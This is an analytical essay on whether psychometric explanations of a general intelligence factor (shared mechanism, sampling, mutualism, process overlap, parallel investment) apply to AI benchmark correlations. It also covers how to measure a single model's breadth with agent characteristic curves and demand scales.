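The study is good evidence that differences between people are a poor guide to which tasks one young adult will do well on the same day. It is much weaker evidence about how that person's abilities are organised, because day-to-day changes in performance can only reveal causes that also change from day to day.

Genes, childhood and schooling differ between people but don't change from day to day within one person, while the weather changes from day to day but is the same for everyone in a town. Two abilities could depend on the same mechanism and still be unrelated from day to day, if the mechanism worked equally well every day. Similarly, if two taps are fed by one tank and the water level never changes, an observer can't use the flow from one tap to predict the flow from the other, even though emptying the tank would stop both.

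Scores can also rise and fall together without a shared ability. A bad night's sleep might affect every task. Mood could produce more complicated patterns. Schmiedek and colleagues suggest that on stressful days people may keep up their effort on the tasks they enjoy and try less hard on the others. They did not measure motivation for individual tasks, so they could not check this.

The period of measurement also matters. Godman and Bellander point out that testing someone occasionally over a year would pick up the effects of the seasons, while testing them many times in a week would pick up the effects of the time of day. The measured structure could differ between the two studies even if the person's abilities were organised in the same way throughout.

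Detrending removed the improvement from practice, but the difference between 2.08 and 1.06 doesn't show that practice on one task helped the others. Everybody practised all nine tasks, so the scores would have risen together even if people had learned each task separately. Comparing last year's AI model with this year's has the same problem.

### Whether a cause must act within individuals

In 2015 the philosopher Naftali Weinberger objected to the idea that a factor could cause differences between people without being a cause within any one person. *What is causal about individual differences?* (Borsboom, 2015) describes the objection and responds to it.

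Weinberger uses Judea Pearl's theory of causation, in which one thing causes another if intervening to change the first would change the second. He argues that a cause in a population must be a cause in at least some part of that population, and so in at least one individual. Anyone who says that differences in the general factor cause differences in IQ scores must then accept that changing, for example, John's intelligence would change his scores as the factor model predicts. On this view, only locally homogeneous constructs could be causes.

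Borsboom replies that a position on the factor is purely relative. If John's value is 1, this means only that about 84 per cent of people are below him. Making John less intelligent could reduce his value to 0, but so could raising everybody else by one standard deviation. His test score relative to theirs would then fall just as the model predicts, even if he stayed the same.

Borsboom compares this with cycling. Vincenzo Nibali won the yellow jersey in the 2014 Tour de France because he finished first. He could have lost it by riding more slowly, but also because somebody else rode faster. By contrast, whether John smokes does not depend on what other people do, so the only way to change it is to change John.

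The reply depends on the test scores also being relative. If John can solve 40 problems, he can still solve 40 after everyone else improves. Borsboom's example may show that a causal reading confined to differences between people is logically possible, but it makes the claim irrelevant to what John can do. Borsboom more or less accepts this. He finds this reading unsatisfying and says that a search for "genes for intelligence" hardly makes sense if it concerns only individual differences.

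On either position, researchers can't infer from a table of scores what would happen if an individual changed. If Weinberger is right, they need evidence about changes within individuals before they can call the factor a cause. If Borsboom is right, they can do so without it, but calling the factor a cause then implies nothing about the effect of changing John.

### What training can reveal

Cognitive training, which usually targets processing speed or working memory, changes individuals. Protzko (2016) argues that this makes it valuable even apart from any benefit to the people trained, because researchers can use it to test the structure of abilities.

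In standard models of intelligence, general ability influences performance on particular tasks. In the factor model described earlier, z = ℓg + e, general ability is g, and e is specific to one test. If this equation held within each of Spearman's schoolboys, raising a boy's g by half a standard deviation would raise his classics score by 0.99 × 0.5, or about 0.50, and his music score by 0.70 × 0.5, or 0.35. Drilling him in Latin verbs would raise e for classics but leave g unchanged, so his music score would not improve.

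A top-down general factor therefore does not imply that training one skill will improve the others, even if the factor is very strong and operates within every individual, so a failure of transfer does not refute it. Transfer requires that the training change the factor itself, or that the skills influence each other directly, as in the theory of mutualism.

Schooling raises the same problem on a larger scale. An extra year of school could raise IQ scores by increasing general ability, or by teaching several separate skills that the tests happen to use. The total score cannot distinguish these explanations, but the pattern of gains across tests might. If general ability increased, the gains should be proportional to each test's loading on the general factor and should extend to tasks that no school teaches. If pupils only learned specific skills, the gains should be concentrated in the skills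 the curriculum covers. These predictions can overlap, because the tests closest to school subjects may also have high loadings, as classics did in Spearman's data.

Schmiedek and colleagues mention earlier findings that two tasks can correlate positively across people even when practicing one does not improve the other. Their own data suggest indirectly that the effects of practice can be specific to the practiced tasks. Before the daily sessions, two slower versions of the working memory tasks had estimated correlations of 0.96 and 0.87 with a separate paper-and-pencil measure of reasoning. After about 100 sessions, both were about 0.50. For perceptual speed, the correlation with a paper-and-pencil measure of the same ability fell from 0.58 to 0.28.

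If practice had mainly improved an ability that working memory and reasoning share, the two rankings of people should have stayed similar. It seems more likely that people acquired skills and strategies suited to the particular tasks, and that some people did so more successfully than others. This evidence about transfer is indirect. A direct test would compare improvements in reasoning between people who practised the tasks and people who did not.

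### From people to AI models

To apply these arguments to AI, one has to decide what corresponds to a person, a day of testing and a course of training:

| In psychology | For AI models |
|---|---|
| Individual | One trained model, with a fixed set of parameters |
| Occasion | One complete run of the tests under stated conditions |
| Intervention | Further training of that model, for example on one task |
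| Population | All the models in the score matrix |

A model run at two effort settings is one individual tested under two conditions, like a person given ten minutes for a test and then an hour. Several of Zhu's 96 configurations can therefore belong to the same individual. A higher effort setting might raise many scores together, but this would show the effect of effort rather than show that the model's skills develop together.

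Vaughan and Birney distinguish differences among people on one test, among tests for one person, and among occasions for one person on one test. A score matrix records differences among models and among tests, but not among occasions, because each cell normally holds a single score. It therefore has no counterpart to the COGITO correlations, and a model's profile across tests cannot replace them.

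Running the same tests on one model 100 times would not show how broad its abilities are. A person tested every day comes to each session in a different mood and with memories of the day before, but a model with fixed parameters and no stored memory starts every run in the same state. Its scores vary mostly because it generates text partly at random. If the random variation on one test is unrelated to that on another, the scores will not correlate across runs, and no factor will appear whether the model is broad or narrow.

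In other respects, models are much easier to study than people. Researchers can routinely run the experiment on a model that would require wiping John's memory. If a model's success rate on a set of questions is 70 per cent, a researcher can put each question to it a thousand times to find out whether it has a 70 per cent chance of getting each one right, or always gets the same 70 per cent right and the rest wrong.

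A researcher can also copy a model exactly, train one copy and leave the other unchanged. By comparing the copies, the researcher can test how that individual model would have differed without the training. Nobody can observe the same person both with and without the training, so the nearest equivalent for people is to compare the averages of two groups.

Populations of models are harder to interpret than populations of people. Psychologists can try to draw a random sample from a population whose members are mostly unrelated. The models in a score matrix are whatever companies and researchers have released, and many share training data, methods or even an earlier set of parameters. Ilić and Gignac left out most of the models on their list for this reason. Twenty versions from four developers contain less information than twenty unrelated models would, so a calculation that treats them as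 independent overstates the certainty of the results.

A developer may train a new version of a model from scratch and keep only the name, such as Claude or GPT. The old and new versions are then like two different people rather than one person at two ages, so the difference between their scores is a between-model difference.

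## What could produce the factor, and what each explanation implies for one model

Anything that makes some models better than others at many tasks at once will produce a positive manifold, meaning that scores on all the tasks correlate positively. Whenever all the correlations in a table are positive, one can extract a single general factor on which every test has a positive loading, as Kovacs and Conway (2016) point out in *Process Overlap Theory*. This is a mathematical result, so finding the factor is no extra evidence for a single cause.

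At least five explanations can account for the same correlations. They differ in what should happen inside one model when someone trains it on a task, improves the supposed common cause, or damages one of its parts.

### One mechanism behind every task

The simplest explanation is that every task uses the same mechanism, and some models have a better version of it. In the factor model z = ℓg + e, g is the quality of that mechanism, and e is skill specific to one task. Two tasks with loadings (ℓ) of 0.9 and 0.8 correlate at 0.72.

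If the equation also holds within each model, as in the earlier example of Spearman's schoolboys, improving the mechanism raises each score in proportion to that score's loading, and damaging the mechanism lowers the scores in the same proportions.

Psychologists have proposed two versions of this idea. In the more common one, g is an ability that a person uses on every test, and its benefits carry over from task to task, as *Psychometric Network Analysis of the Hungarian WAIS* describes. In the version that Arthur Jensen preferred, g is a property such as mental speed, which affects many separate abilities. For a language model, the first version would mean that one part does the reasoning for every task, and that a researcher could in principle find and remove that part. Under the second, g would be a property of the whole network, such as its size.

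Nobody has established what the general factor, g, is in people. Kovacs and Conway call the condition of white matter, which connects the brain's regions, a promising candidate, but it explains only about 10 per cent of the variance in g.

### Many small skills

In 1916 the British psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed that a general factor can appear without any general element. In his theory, each test draws on many small, independent units, which he called bonds, and two tests correlate because they share some of them.

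Suppose there are 1,000 small skills, each with a variance of 1 across models and unrelated to the others. Each task uses a random half of them, and a model's score is the sum of its strengths in those 500 skills. Any two tasks have about 250 skills in common, and only these contribute to the covariance:

r = 250 / 500 = 0.5

With a dozen tasks, the chance that a given skill plays a part in all of them is only one in 4,096.

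If one task uses a share p of the skills and another uses a share q, their correlation is √p × √q. A one-factor model with loadings of √p and √q gives the same correlation. Kovacs and Conway cite mathematical work showing that no statistical method can distinguish sampling from a real general factor.

The average correlation between AI benchmarks was 0.56 in Burnell and colleagues' study, according to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, and 0.73 in Ilić and Gignac's. On this theory, a typical task would therefore have to use 56 or 73 per cent of all the small skills. That is possible, since every task involves reading a question and writing an answer, but it seems high for a test as narrow as school arithmetic. Jensen and the psychologist Hans Eysenck made a similar objection about people, noting that some very narrow tests have high loadings. Van der Maas,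 Kan and colleagues (2017), in *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence*, are not sure that this finding is robust.

The wide spread of models' scores is a bigger problem for the sampling explanation. Suppose a model has an even chance of having each small skill, and its score is the percentage of a task's skills that it has. With 500 independent skills per task, the scores would have a standard deviation of only 2.2 points. The standard deviation on GSM8K in Ilić and Gignac's data was 21.41, which would require fewer than six skills per task. So sampling easily explains the correlations but not the large gaps between models, unless small differences in skills have large effects on scores or strong models have more of the small skills in general, which would need its own explanation.

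Within one model, training that equally improves all 500 skills that one task uses should improve performance on a second task half as much, because the second task uses 250 of those skills. If 100 skills were removed at random, every task would lose about a tenth of the skills it uses.

### Skills that help each other grow

van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues proposed another explanation in *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence* (2006), using equations that biologists apply to ecosystems. They call it mutualism. Skills start out unrelated, but each one helps others develop. For example, a better short-term memory makes it easier to learn good strategies, and good strategies make memory more efficient.

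Each skill grows quickly at first and then levels off when

xᵢ = Kᵢ + the sum of Mᵢⱼxⱼ over all the other skills j

Here xᵢ is the final level of skill i, Kᵢ is its own resource limit (the level it would reach without help), and Mᵢⱼ is how much skill j helps it. The main simulation had 16 skills, an average K of 3, and M set to 0.05 between every pair of skills. A typical skill therefore levels off at x = 3 + 15 × 0.05 × x, which gives x = 12, four times the level it would reach alone.

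With equal links, solving all 16 equations together gives

xᵢ = 0.95 × (Kᵢ + 0.2S)

where S is the sum of all 16 resources. S affects every skill, so it behaves like a general factor, although it is only a total of unrelated quantities. If each K has a variance of 1, the part in brackets has a variance of 2.04, and its covariance between two skills is 1.04. The correlation is 1.04 / 2.04, or 0.51. The simulation of 1,000 people also produced correlations close to 0.5, and a one-factor model fitted them well.

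Two people could have the same S, one because of strong memory resources and the other because of strong language resources. The result also doesn't depend on every skill helping every other. van der Maas and colleagues still found positive correlations when many links were zero and a few were negative.

Raising one skill's K by 1 raises that skill by 1.14 and each of the other fifteen by 0.19, a sixth as much. A study that measured only one other skill could easily miss such a small effect, yet the fifteen gains add up to 2.86, more than the gain in the trained skill.

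Training the skill with the highest loading also won't necessarily help the others most. One skill had the highest loading both in a simulation where it strongly influenced all the others and in one where all the others strongly influenced it. In the second simulation, raising its K would help the other skills about half as much as in the first, and less than raising any other skill's K would.

The timing of training also matters. The skills' final levels depend on the resources and the links, not on where the skills started. If practice pushes a skill above its final level without changing K, the skill eventually falls back and the others gain nothing lasting. A language model's skills stop growing when training stops, so extra training in mathematics could help its coding only if its coding is still developing. Similarly, losing one skill after development need not affect the others, even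 if they needed it to grow.

Some evidence from people supports mutualism. In *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development During Late Adolescence*, a study of 785 people aged 14 to 25, those with larger vocabularies later improved more in reasoning, and those who reasoned better later improved more in vocabulary. Kievit, Hofman and Nation (2019), in *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning in Young Children*, found the same pattern in 227 children aged 6 to 8. Both studies were observational, so something else, such as good schooling, might explain part of the pattern.

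### A few general processes that limit many tasks

Kovacs and Conway's process overlap theory resembles sampling, except that some processes are used far more widely than others. A few executive processes, such as keeping a goal in mind or suppressing a habitual response, are used in many kinds of task. Each task also needs more specialised processes, such as spatial or verbal ones.

Suppose there are three unrelated executive processes. Task A uses the first and second, task B the second and third, and task C the first and third. Each task also uses one specialised process of its own. If every process has a variance of 1 and each task's score is the sum of its processes, each task has a variance of 3 and shares a variance of 1 with each of the others. All three correlations are therefore 1/3, which produces a general factor even though no process is common to all three tasks.

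*How Executive Processes Explain the Overlap between Working Memory Capacity and Fluid Intelligence* describes executive processes as a bottleneck, so strength elsewhere cannot fully make up for a weak one. Simple sums leave out this important part of the theory, but multiplying probabilities roughly represents it. If a model keeps track of its goal 50 per cent of the time and does the specialised part correctly 90 per cent of the time, it succeeds 45 per cent of the time. Perfecting the specialised skill raises this to only 50 per cent, while improving goal tracking to 90 per cent raises it to 81 per cent.

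Kovacs and Conway describe experiments that suggest such a bottleneck in people. Participants watched two streams of letters and digits, read out the letters from one stream, and sometimes had to switch streams when a sign appeared. Some did not follow the instruction to switch, though they could repeat it correctly afterwards. Almost everybody who scored more than one standard deviation below average on a reasoning test made this mistake, and hardly anyone above average did. When given feedback after each trial, the people who had made the mistake reached normal performance, so they were able to do the task.

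The evidence for particular executive processes is less clear. In *In Search of the Executive Cognitive Processes Proposed by Process-Overlap Theory*, Frischkorn and von Bastian (2021) reanalysed results from tasks that measure inhibition, shifting between tasks, and removing items from memory. They found that general factors reflecting processing speed correlated moderately with reasoning, but processing speed is not one of the executive processes they were looking for.

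### Developers who improve every skill separately

Finally, the skills may be unrelated inside a model. A developer with more money, data, staff or computing power can improve mathematics, coding and law separately. Its models will then be better at all three than those of a developer with fewer resources.

Suppose a model's score on each task is the sum of its developer's resources, with a variance of 9, and an independent part for that task, with a variance of 1:

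r = 9 / (9 + 1) = 0.9

With five such tasks, the first component explains (1 + 4 × 0.9) / 5, or 92 per cent, of the variance, close to the 90 per cent that Krakauer found on five tests. This example involves no transfer. The correlations would be the same if each "model" were a bundle of five unrelated programs, one for each task.

In one simulation, van der Maas and colleagues removed all the links between skills and gave the skills resources that correlated at 0.5. The final skills also correlated at about 0.5, and one factor again fitted the data.

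Krakauer notes that AI companies work to improve their scores on known benchmarks, which has no equivalent in ordinary intelligence testing. His finding that one component still explains 77 per cent of the variance after he removes the time trend does not rule out parallel investment. Removing the trend accounts for budgets rising over the years, but not for budget differences between large and small developers that release models at the same time.

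Parallel investment produces a correlation of 0.9 only if developers spread their efforts very evenly. If they had different priorities, the independent parts would vary more and the correlation would fall. This explanation also does not predict that a model will do well on a new kind of test that its developer has not prepared for, unless the preparation for other tests transfers to it.

### What should happen inside one model

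In the sampling, mutualism and process overlap explanations, the general factor summarises many causes. Van der Maas, Kan and colleagues compare this kind of factor to an economic index, which summarises an economy without causing anything in it. Nobody can improve such a factor directly, so the third column of this table describes what would have to improve instead.

| Explanation | Train one task | Improve the supposed common cause | Damage one part |
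|---|---|---|---|
| Shared mechanism | Other tasks improve only if the training improves the mechanism | A better mechanism improves every task, in proportion to its loading | Damage to the mechanism harms every task, and damage to a task-specific skill harms one |
| Sampling | Other tasks improve according to how many of the trained skills they use | Improving all the small skills improves every task | Losing one small skill slightly harms every task that uses it |
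| Mutualism | Other skills improve a little if they are still growing | More resources for every skill, or stronger links, improve all of them during training | Other skills may be unaffected, unless the damage comes while they are growing |
| Process overlap | Other tasks improve only if the training improves a process that they also need | A better executive process improves the tasks that it limits | Damage to an executive process harms many tasks, and damage to a specialised process harms few |
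| Parallel investment | Other tasks stay the same | More resources improve every task only if the developer spends them on every task | Only the damaged task suffers |

Several cells are conditional, so many single results would fit more than one explanation. For example, if training in mathematics also improved coding, that would count against pure parallel investment, but it could happen under any of the other explanations. The pattern of gains across tasks would be more informative. Improving a shared mechanism should help tasks in proportion to their loadings, whichever task the developer trained. Under sampling, gains should be largest on tasks similar to the trained one, provided that similar tasks share more skills. If tasks drew their skills completely at random, both explanations would predict the same pattern.

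### What failed transfer can refute

If training a model on one task doesn't improve its performance on others, that does not refute a shared mechanism, because the training may have improved only e, the skill specific to that task. For example, a model trained on questions about tax forms might learn where each figure goes on the form, and there is no reason to expect that to help it with chemistry.

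Failed transfer is still some evidence. Suppose a researcher thinks a shared mechanism and parallel investment are equally likely, and that this training had a 50 per cent chance of improving the mechanism if there is one. Parallel investment makes failure certain and a shared mechanism makes it 50 per cent likely, so the probability of a shared mechanism after a failure is

0.5 × 0.5 / (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1) = 1/3

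If the training had only a 10 per cent chance of improving the mechanism, the probability would fall only to 47 per cent. Repeated failures with very different kinds of training would be stronger evidence than repeated failures with similar training, which would add little because every attempt could have missed the mechanism for the same reason.

Failed transfer is stronger evidence against claims about how training works. Suppose someone predicts that training a model on mathematics will improve its general reasoning and therefore its coding. If its coding does not improve, the prediction is wrong. If the training broadly improved the small skills used in the trained task, failed transfer is also evidence against the view that the other tasks share many of those skills.

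To refute a proposed shared mechanism, researchers would have to improve it and find no gain on the tasks that supposedly depend on it. They would also need a separate measure showing that the mechanism had improved. Otherwise, a defender could dismiss every failure by saying that the training had not improved it.

Brain injuries raise a similar difficulty. Kovacs and Conway point out that some injuries impair spatial abilities but not verbal ones, while others do the reverse. They argue that this would be impossible if people used one general ability for both, but accept that a defender of g could say the injuries affected only specific abilities. In the factor model, this would mean that the injuries lowered e and left g unchanged. The injuries show that verbal and spatial performance depend partly on different things, which most versions of the shared-mechanism theory already allow.

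### A shared mechanism in language models

A shared mechanism is more plausible for language models than for people. A language model uses the same parameters for every task, and most of its early training has a single objective, predicting text. Krakauer suggests that this common design and objective could be the mechanism behind the factor. To predict text about law, physics or cookery well, a model has to track what words refer to, follow an argument and use what came earlier. A model that gets better at these things should improve in many subjects at once, including some its developer never worked on separately.

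The high correlations between very different benchmarks fit a shared mechanism well. Parallel investment can also explain them, but only if every developer spreads its efforts evenly, which a shared mechanism doesn't require.

But something that all models share equally can't explain why some are better than others. A model that can't read its input fails every task, yet reading contributes almost nothing to the factor if all the models read equally well. The same is true of a common design and of training text that every model has seen. A shared mechanism could produce the factor only if its quality varied from model to model, and testing this would require measuring that quality separately from the benchmark scores.

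A single network could contain many separate skills, just as one computer can run unrelated programs. Models' scores on the picture puzzles correlated at only 0.09 with their standard benchmark averages, so the puzzles may depend on a different skill, though only ten models took them.

Krakauer tried to settle the question by checking whether the same tests group together in different periods. He would take stable groupings as a sign of real computational structure. He removed the first component separately for models from March 2023 to March 2024 and for those from April to September 2024. The remaining correlation between school arithmetic and graduate-level science was similar in both periods, at −0.74 and −0.77, but the correlation between competition mathematics and graduate-level science fell from +0.92 to +0.13. He calls the result mixed, and concludes that the broad division between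 reasoning and carrying out procedures is mechanistic, while the finer groupings depend on the choice of models.

The grouping's stability across the two periods is weak evidence for a mechanism. Each period had at most eight models, and removing a component pushes the leftover correlations below zero on average. Developers with stable priorities could also produce a stable grouping without any shared computation. Even if the grouping is real, it describes the correlations left after removing the general factor, so it can't show what causes that factor.

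More than one of these explanations can be true at once. Van der Maas and colleagues think a full account of human intelligence may need a general cause, sampling and mutualism. In AI, investment and a shared mechanism are especially easy to combine, because investment can pay for the mechanism. A rich developer might pay for a larger network that understands all text better, or for a separate set of practice problems for each benchmark. Both could produce the same score matrix, but only the larger network would give the developer a reason to expect good results on tasks it had not prepared for.

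## Measuring how broad a single model is

In principle, one row of a score matrix is enough to measure how completely a model covers tasks up to a given difficulty, but only if the scores in that row are comparable.

### Why raw scores cannot show unevenness

In the scores given earlier, Claude Fable 5.2 was 18.5 points lower on AutomationBench (51.4) than on the coding test FrontierSWE v2 (69.9). That gap does not necessarily mean the model is weak at office work, because it also depends on which tasks the tests include. If both scores are percentages of tasks completed, and AutomationBench's makers dropped a quarter of their tasks, all ones that this model fails, its score would rise to 68.5 (51.4 / 0.75) and the gap would shrink to 1.4 points. If they dropped 30 per cent, again all tasks it fails, the same model would score 73.4 and office work would look like its strength.

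A percentage score therefore depends on both the model and the questions. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) points out that 70 per cent on one set of logic benchmarks need not reflect more ability than 50 per cent on another, let alone on benchmarks that test something else.

Measuring how much a model's scores vary across tasks does not solve the problem. *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues, 2021) compares two imaginary agents, which could be people, animals or programs. Each agent attempts six tasks of four questions and gets 15 of the 24 questions right. Agent a gets two or three questions right in every task. Agent b gets full or nearly full marks in four tasks and nothing in the other two. The variance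 of the task scores is 0.016 for agent a and 0.203 for agent b, so agent a looks much more even.

But the questions also belong to four subjects, and agent a fails every question in one of them, even the easy ones. Agent b consistently does well on easy questions and fails hard ones. Most people would probably call b more general.

Measuring variance across single questions instead of tasks is no better. When every answer is either right or wrong, the variance is p(1 − p), where p is the share of right answers. Any agent that answers 15 out of 24 questions correctly therefore has a variance of 0.234, whichever questions it fails.

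The missing information is how difficult each task is. *Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks* (Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo, 2018) compares two calculators. Nobody would call a calculator general if it could multiply only even numbers. An ordinary pocket calculator also fails at some multiplications, when the numbers have too many digits, but people still consider it general for multiplication because it can do all of them up to a certain size, and size is a reasonable measure of how demanding a multiplication is.

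### The agent characteristic curve

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues turn this idea into a formula. Suppose that every task has a difficulty h, which starts at 0 for trivial tasks. An agent characteristic curve plots ψ(h), the share of tasks of difficulty h that the agent completes. The agent's capability is the area under this curve:

Ψ = ∫ ψ(h) dh

An agent that completes every task up to difficulty 10 and none beyond has a capability of 10. An agent that completes half the tasks at every difficulty up to 20 has the same capability. To distinguish them, one multiplies each success rate by its difficulty before adding up:

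M = ∫ h ψ(h) dh

Dividing M by Ψ gives the average difficulty of the agent's successes, with every level of difficulty counting equally. For a given capability, this average is as low as possible when the agent's successes fill the range from the bottom without gaps. The curve is then a step, and the average is half the capability, Ψ / 2. So twice the average minus the capability is zero for a step and positive for any other curve. Multiplying that difference by Ψ and taking the square root gives the spread:

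S = √(2M − Ψ²)

Spread has the same units as difficulty. Generality is 1/S, which is infinite for a perfect step. Here are three invented models, all with a capability of 10:

| Model | Tasks completed | M | Spread S | Generality 1/S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| J | All up to difficulty 10 | 50 | 0 | Infinite |
| K | All up to 5, then half up to 15 | 62.5 | 5 | 0.2 |
| L | Half up to 20 | 100 | 10 | 0.1 |

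For model K, the area is 5 + 0.5 × 10 = 10. The tasks up to difficulty 5 contribute 12.5 to M and the harder ones contribute 50, so S = √(125 − 100) = 5.

This calculation doesn't use other models' results. Adding a hundred weak models to a study could change the general factor, but J, K and L would keep the same values. This is true only if the difficulties are set independently of the models, such as by the size of a maze or the time that people need. If researchers instead rate a task as hard because most models fail it, as in Epoch AI's index, the measure again depends on which models are included. It also no longer shows the uneven profile that the models share, because a task that every model fails is rated as hard, so failing it doesn't look uneven.

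The formula also does not distinguish specialisation from unreliability. Model L might complete all the mathematics tasks and none of the law tasks, or it might succeed on half of its attempts at any task. Both would produce a flat curve at 50 per cent and a spread of 10, though only the specialist is narrow in the ordinary sense. Repeated runs would show which is the case, as in the earlier example of a 70 per cent success rate.

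### How the difficulty scale changes the result

Spread depends on the units of difficulty, so Hernández-Orallo and colleagues also define a normalised generality for comparing different kinds of test. It is 1 for a step, 0 for an agent whose success rate is the same at every difficulty, and −1 for one that completes only the hardest tasks. If q is the highest difficulty in the test, a flat curve has a squared spread of C = Ψ(q − Ψ), and the published formula is

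γ = −√((S² − C) / C)

As written, this formula takes the square root of a negative number for every agent with less spread than a flat curve. The stated range of −1 to 1 makes sense if one takes the square root of the absolute value and then restores the sign. On this reading, with difficulties up to 20, model J has a normalised generality of 1, model K 0.87 and model L 0.

The test designer's choices still affect the result after normalising. Suppose someone adds ten units of trivial tasks below the existing ones, and model L completes them all. Its spread stays at 10, but its normalised generality rises from 0 to 0.71. Measuring the difficulty of the same tasks on a different scale can also change the spread. If a new scale compressed the difficulties between 5 and 15 into the range from 5 to 7, model K's spread would fall from 5 to 1.

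The choice of difficulty scale also affects results on real data. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues analysed 419 programs that sort 150 iris flowers into three species. They measured a flower's difficulty in two ways: by how many of its ten most similar flowers belonged to other species, and by how many questions a decision tree needed to classify it. The average normalised generality was 0.75 on the first scale and 0.84 on the second. The most general program was a kind of decision tree on one scale and a support vector machine, a quite different method, on the other. The correlation between capability and generality changed from −0.32 to +0.11.

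### Mazes and letter series

The measure's most useful test is on people, because its results can be compared with an ordinary factor analysis of the same answers. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues gave 496 people 23 mazes. Each maze was a grid with yellow dots, and the aim was to find a route that collected as many dots as possible. A maze's difficulty depended on features such as its size, dot density and number of steps.

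No single factor explained more than 12.3 per cent of the variance, so these data contain no dominant general factor. The average normalised generality was also low, at 0.31. But some individuals were very general, solving nearly everything up to their own limit. Another 66 participants (13.3 per cent) had negative generality, because they tended to fail easier mazes and solve harder ones. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues suggest that they may have used strategies that work only for some mazes, such as always grabbing the nearest dots or staying in the middle.

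So a person can cover a range of tasks evenly in a population with hardly any general factor, as models E to H did in the invented example earlier. Each variable here was one maze that a person either solved or did not, and single pass-or-fail items usually correlate weakly, which makes the low factor share less surprising. With only 23 mazes, luck also affects any one person's curve. The tasks were all mazes, so the results don't show whether the same people were good at anything else.

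Capability and generality were almost unrelated in this study, with a correlation of 0.03. More capable people were no less general, so the maze results do not support a version of Spearman's law of diminishing returns that replaces the general factor with individual generality.

The second study compared 48 people with 12 programs on letter series, where the task is to continue a sequence or fill in a missing letter. It used a difficulty scale from computer science, which rates a series as harder if the program needed to generate it is longer or takes more time to run. The scale uses no human results, yet it predicted fairly well which series people found hard. The people's average normalised generality was 0.45.

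Two of the programs, called repdiff and alternate, looked for regular steps through the alphabet. Their capabilities were between 11 and 12, which is high for this test, but they were less general than most of the people. They solved some difficult series with regular steps but failed on simple ones with any other pattern. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues plot repdiff alongside a person who has lower capability but higher generality. A ranking by capability alone would put the program first and hide its failures on easy series.

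MagicHaskeller writes small programs from examples and was not designed for letter series, but it scored near the middle of the human group on both measures. Programs that always answered with the same letter were neither capable nor general, although the one that always answered "a" looked more general because "a" happened to be the answer to a few easy problems. With so few questions, a coincidence like this can change an individual's result.

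Machines are sometimes more general than people. On another benchmark, which used a simple artificial environment, a basic learning algorithm was about as capable as the human participants and more general. The comparison depends on the range of tasks, and the algorithm could do nothing outside that environment.

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues state that a population with a strong general factor can include very specialised agents. But they write that perfect correlations between tests would necessarily make every agent perfectly general. This is true for pass-or-fail items, because each agent would have to pass all of them or none, but not for percentage scores, as in the earlier example of models A to D.

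### Why an average is not a measure of breadth

Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) argue in *On the Measure of a Model* that researchers should evaluate language models by generality instead of intelligence. They say that intelligence has no stable definition, while generality requires no assumption about a hidden mental quantity or a fixed list of important tasks. The argument is attractive, but they define generality in two incompatible ways.

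It first defines generality as a model's expected performance, meaning its average score over all tasks, weighted by how common each task is. Dhar and colleagues illustrate their ideas with robots that play handball, badminton and polo. Suppose one robot scores 0.6 at all three sports, while another scores 0.9 at handball and badminton and 0 at polo. If the sports are equally common, both robots average 0.6, so they count as equally general under this definition, even though one cannot play polo at all. If polo became rarer, the robot that cannot play it would count as more general.

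Dhar and colleagues themselves explain the problem a page later. Two systems with the same average may differ completely, because one may fail only on trivial tasks and the other only on the hardest. They conclude that an evaluation has to use the shape of the agent characteristic curve, and they offer a formula for its spread:

S² = ∫ (h − h̄)² ψ(h) dh

Here h̄ is the average difficulty of the model's successes, M / Ψ, and generality is again 1/S. In a footnote, *On the Measure of a Model* credits this formula to Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, but theirs measures how far the successes are from filling the difficulty range from the bottom up, while this one measures how far they are from their average difficulty.

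A perfect step shows the difference. If a model completes everything up to difficulty Ψ and nothing beyond, h̄ is Ψ / 2, and the integral is

S² = ∫ (h − Ψ/2)² dh, from 0 to Ψ, = Ψ³ / 12

This should be zero for a measure of breadth up to a given difficulty, but it grows with the cube of capability. A model that completes every task up to difficulty 20 therefore gets a lower generality than one that completes every task up to 10, although it can do everything the weaker model can and more. The table adds that stronger model, N, and a narrow specialist, P:

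| Model | Tasks completed | Capability | Spread, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues | Spread, Dhar and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| J | All up to 10 | 10 | 0 | 9.1 |
| K | All up to 5, then half up to 15 | 10 | 5 | 13.9 |
| L | Half up to 20 | 10 | 10 | 18.3 |
| N | All up to 20 | 20 | 0 | 25.8 |
| P | Only those from 15 to 16 | 1 | 5.5 | 0.3 |

Models J, K and L have equal capability, and both formulas rank them in the same order. When capability differs, the newer formula gives badly wrong results. Model P fails every task below difficulty 15, but the newer formula rates it by far the most general of the five because its few successes are close together.

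Dividing by Ψ to get an ordinary variance would not fix the formula, since a perfect step would still have a variance of Ψ² / 12. The paper's case for measuring generality does not depend on this formula, and the one the paper cites is a better measure. But anyone who used the printed version to compare models would mostly favor weak ones.

### Ability profiles on demand scales

Unlike mazes, the questions that language models answer have no obvious size, so someone has to grade how hard each one is. Zhou and colleagues wrote 18 scales to do this. Eleven cover abilities such as logical reasoning, spatial reasoning and understanding what other people believe, five cover fields of knowledge, and two cover how unusual a question is and how long it takes. Each scale runs from 0 to "5 or above", with a description and three example questions for every level.

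GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, used these descriptions to grade 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. Its grades agreed well with the consensus of five people, with an average agreement of 0.86, where 1 is perfect.

Zhou and colleagues measure a model's ability on one scale using only the questions on which no other demand is higher. They plot the model's success rate at each level and fit an S-shaped curve. The ability is the level at which the curve crosses 50 per cent. Meta's Llama-3.1-405B has an ability of 4.3 in knowledge of the natural sciences and got 62 per cent of the selected questions right. If the set contained 500 copies of every level-5 question, that percentage would drop below 40, but the ability would still be 4.3. Measuring ability this way avoids the problem with the AutomationBench score, where a change in the mixture of tasks looked like a change in the model.

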